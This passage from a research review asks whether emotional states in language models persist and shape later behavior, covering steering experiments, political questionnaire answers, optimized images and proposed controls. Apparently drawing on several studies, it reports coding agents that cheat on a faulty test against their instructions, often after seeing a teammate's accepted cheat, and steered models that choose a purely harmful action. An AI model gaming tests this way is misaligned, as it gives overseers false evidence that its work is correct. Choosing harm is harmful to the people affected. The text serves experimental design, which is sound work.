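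These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers tried several settings of each feature and reported the best. Performance usually fell at the extremes, which may reflect damage from strong steering rather than an effect of emotion. However, changing randomly chosen features caused about 71% less variation in performance than changing the emotional ones. This is good evidence that the emotional features mattered, although the researchers made the comparison only on a logic test.

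The experiment rules out emotional words in the prompt as the cause, but not emotional words that the model writes. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* shows that steering can produce such words. A small open model completed neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". None of its completions contained words such as "guilty", "stupid" or "worthless" without steering, but all ten did under the strongest steering toward pain. An agent that writes such words into its plan will have them in its context at every later step.

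Berg and Kaiser separated these two effects in another version of their experiment. They steered the model while it described one of the zones, then stopped. They measured its preference once with the original cache and once with a cache that the model had recomputed from the same words without steering. The preference in the first case is the sum of two parts:

m(original) = m(recomputed) + Δm

The first part is the effect of the words, and Δm is the effect of what only the original cache contained. In OLMo-2-32B, both generally grew with steering strength. Steering in the opposite direction during the recomputation could reverse the preference the words had created.

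The hidden trace also doesn't seem to be a changed memory of the text, because steering had little effect on how accurately most of the models could repeat an earlier description word for word. So emotional words are not the only thing that can affect a later choice.

### Political answers and harmful choices

In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested steering on a task with no obvious connection to the model's own emotions. They had models complete the German voter-advice questionnaire, which compares a person's policy views with those of political parties. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions shifted individual answers to the left and negative emotions shifted them to the right. The ranking of the parties did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions.

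Knowing the model's emotion therefore wouldn't help predict which party it would match best. A ranking combines many answers, so a few can change without affecting it. Positive steering might also have changed individual answers by making "agree" more likely whatever the statement is, which would look like a shift to the left if agreeing more often meant taking the left-wing position. Rewording every statement to say the opposite would test this. The effect may not be general, since Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%.

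Steering can also have effects that emotional text does not. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that models steered toward pain often chose harmful actions. In 75% of trials, one model pressed a button whose only effect was harm. Steering in random directions produced harmful choices in 8% to 19% of trials, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model. The researchers also tested the model without steering, using 140 saved conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit it. It pressed the harmful button in none of 560 first choices. Steering can therefore show that an internal direction can cause a behavior, but not that an ordinary unpleasant conversation would.

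### Images that look like noise to people

Images can affect a model without adding any words to the context. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes 256-by-256-pixel images that researchers adjusted until models preferred them as strongly as possible, and others that models strongly disliked. Both kinds look like noise to people. The researchers adjusted the images using only models' choices between two options, but the images also changed how models described their own state, the tone of their replies and their behavior on other tasks. The Center sees this as evidence that the different measures reflect the same underlying condition.

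The images rule out written emotional words as the cause, but not emotional content. When the researchers asked models what they saw, the models described "Adorable kittens and cats" and a smiling woman with a laughing baby in the pleasant images, and a disfigured face with blood in the unpleasant ones. A picture of kittens could make a model's writing more cheerful, just as a paragraph about kittens could. Researchers could test whether anything more is involved by comparing the optimized images with ordinary photographs of the things the models describe.

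### Cheating that carries over without emotion

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes carryover that has no obvious connection to emotion. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so honest code always failed it. Their instructions prohibited code that handled particular test inputs as special cases. In some conditions, the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

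Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid then gave agents a second problem and an empty record:

| Who solved the second problem | Cheated if the first record showed an accepted cheat | Cheated if the first record was empty |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
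| A fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

With 168 agents per condition in the second row, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The event that changed the agents' behavior in the top row was only a label marking someone else's code as accepted. If the first problem had been a frustrating bug instead, the result might have looked like the effect of a mood, because the change continued on a new problem and mostly disappeared in a fresh conversation. In their reasoning, agents often treated the acceptance as permission to cheat. Adding a line about an audit that reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents also saw a working method in the record, which may be why most of them copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

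The carryover may still have involved an internal state, but not an emotional one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid used a probe for the idea that cheating was allowed. Its scale ran from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was permitted. The average reading was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels, though the margins of error overlap. Still, the results show that a researcher who looks only for desperation could overlook a different state that explains the behavior better.

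The second problem was also a programming task with a faulty test, so this is carryover to a similar task rather than an unrelated one. Carryover doesn't always occur. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where the submissions had no labels, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem.

### Controls for a convincing experiment

To find out whether an emotional state makes the coding agent cut corners, researchers would need several versions of what happens before it receives the spreadsheets. The last two columns of this table show whether it should then cut corners more often than usual:

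| Control | What happens before the spreadsheets | If a lasting emotional state is responsible | If emotional words are responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral text | The agent reads a log of routine tests, as long as the log of failures | No | No |
| Emotion words without an emotional situation | The agent fixes the bug, then sorts a word list containing "desperate" and "hopeless" | No | Yes |
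| An emotional situation without emotion words | The agent fails five times, and the log records only error codes | Yes | No |
| Removal of the text | The agent fails five times, then the software deletes the log but keeps the cache for later text | Yes, if the cache holds the state | No, if no emotional words remain |
| A non-emotional habit | The agent sees a colleague's accepted report that skipped some files | No | No |

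In the third version, researchers would also have to replace the agent's own replies, because these could put emotional words back into the context. For example, Gemma wrote that it was "at a complete loss" after several rejections.

Starting a new conversation would not be enough to test the fourth version, because it removes both the words and the cache. Vaid's fresh agents lost both, so the drop from 70% to 39% doesn't show which mattered. A test could separate the two by removing the earlier words, then comparing the results when the cache for the later text is kept and when it is recomputed from the words that remain.

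The fifth version would show how much an ordinary example can change the agent's behavior. If the colleague's report increased corner-cutting as much as five failures did, researchers would have to rule out that the agent was just continuing a pattern of poor work. They could do so by comparing failures after careful work with failures after careless work.

Researchers who use steering also need to check what else it changes. *Desiderata for Functional Welfare Experiments on LLMs* points out that the direction for how well a model is doing also indicates whether it is achieving its goal. An agent steered in the positive direction might stop cutting corners because it thinks the job is going well, not because it is calmer. Asking it how many files it has converted would help detect this.

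Detecting a small difference between the versions would require a large experiment. If removing emotional words lowered the cheating rate only from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding the drop.
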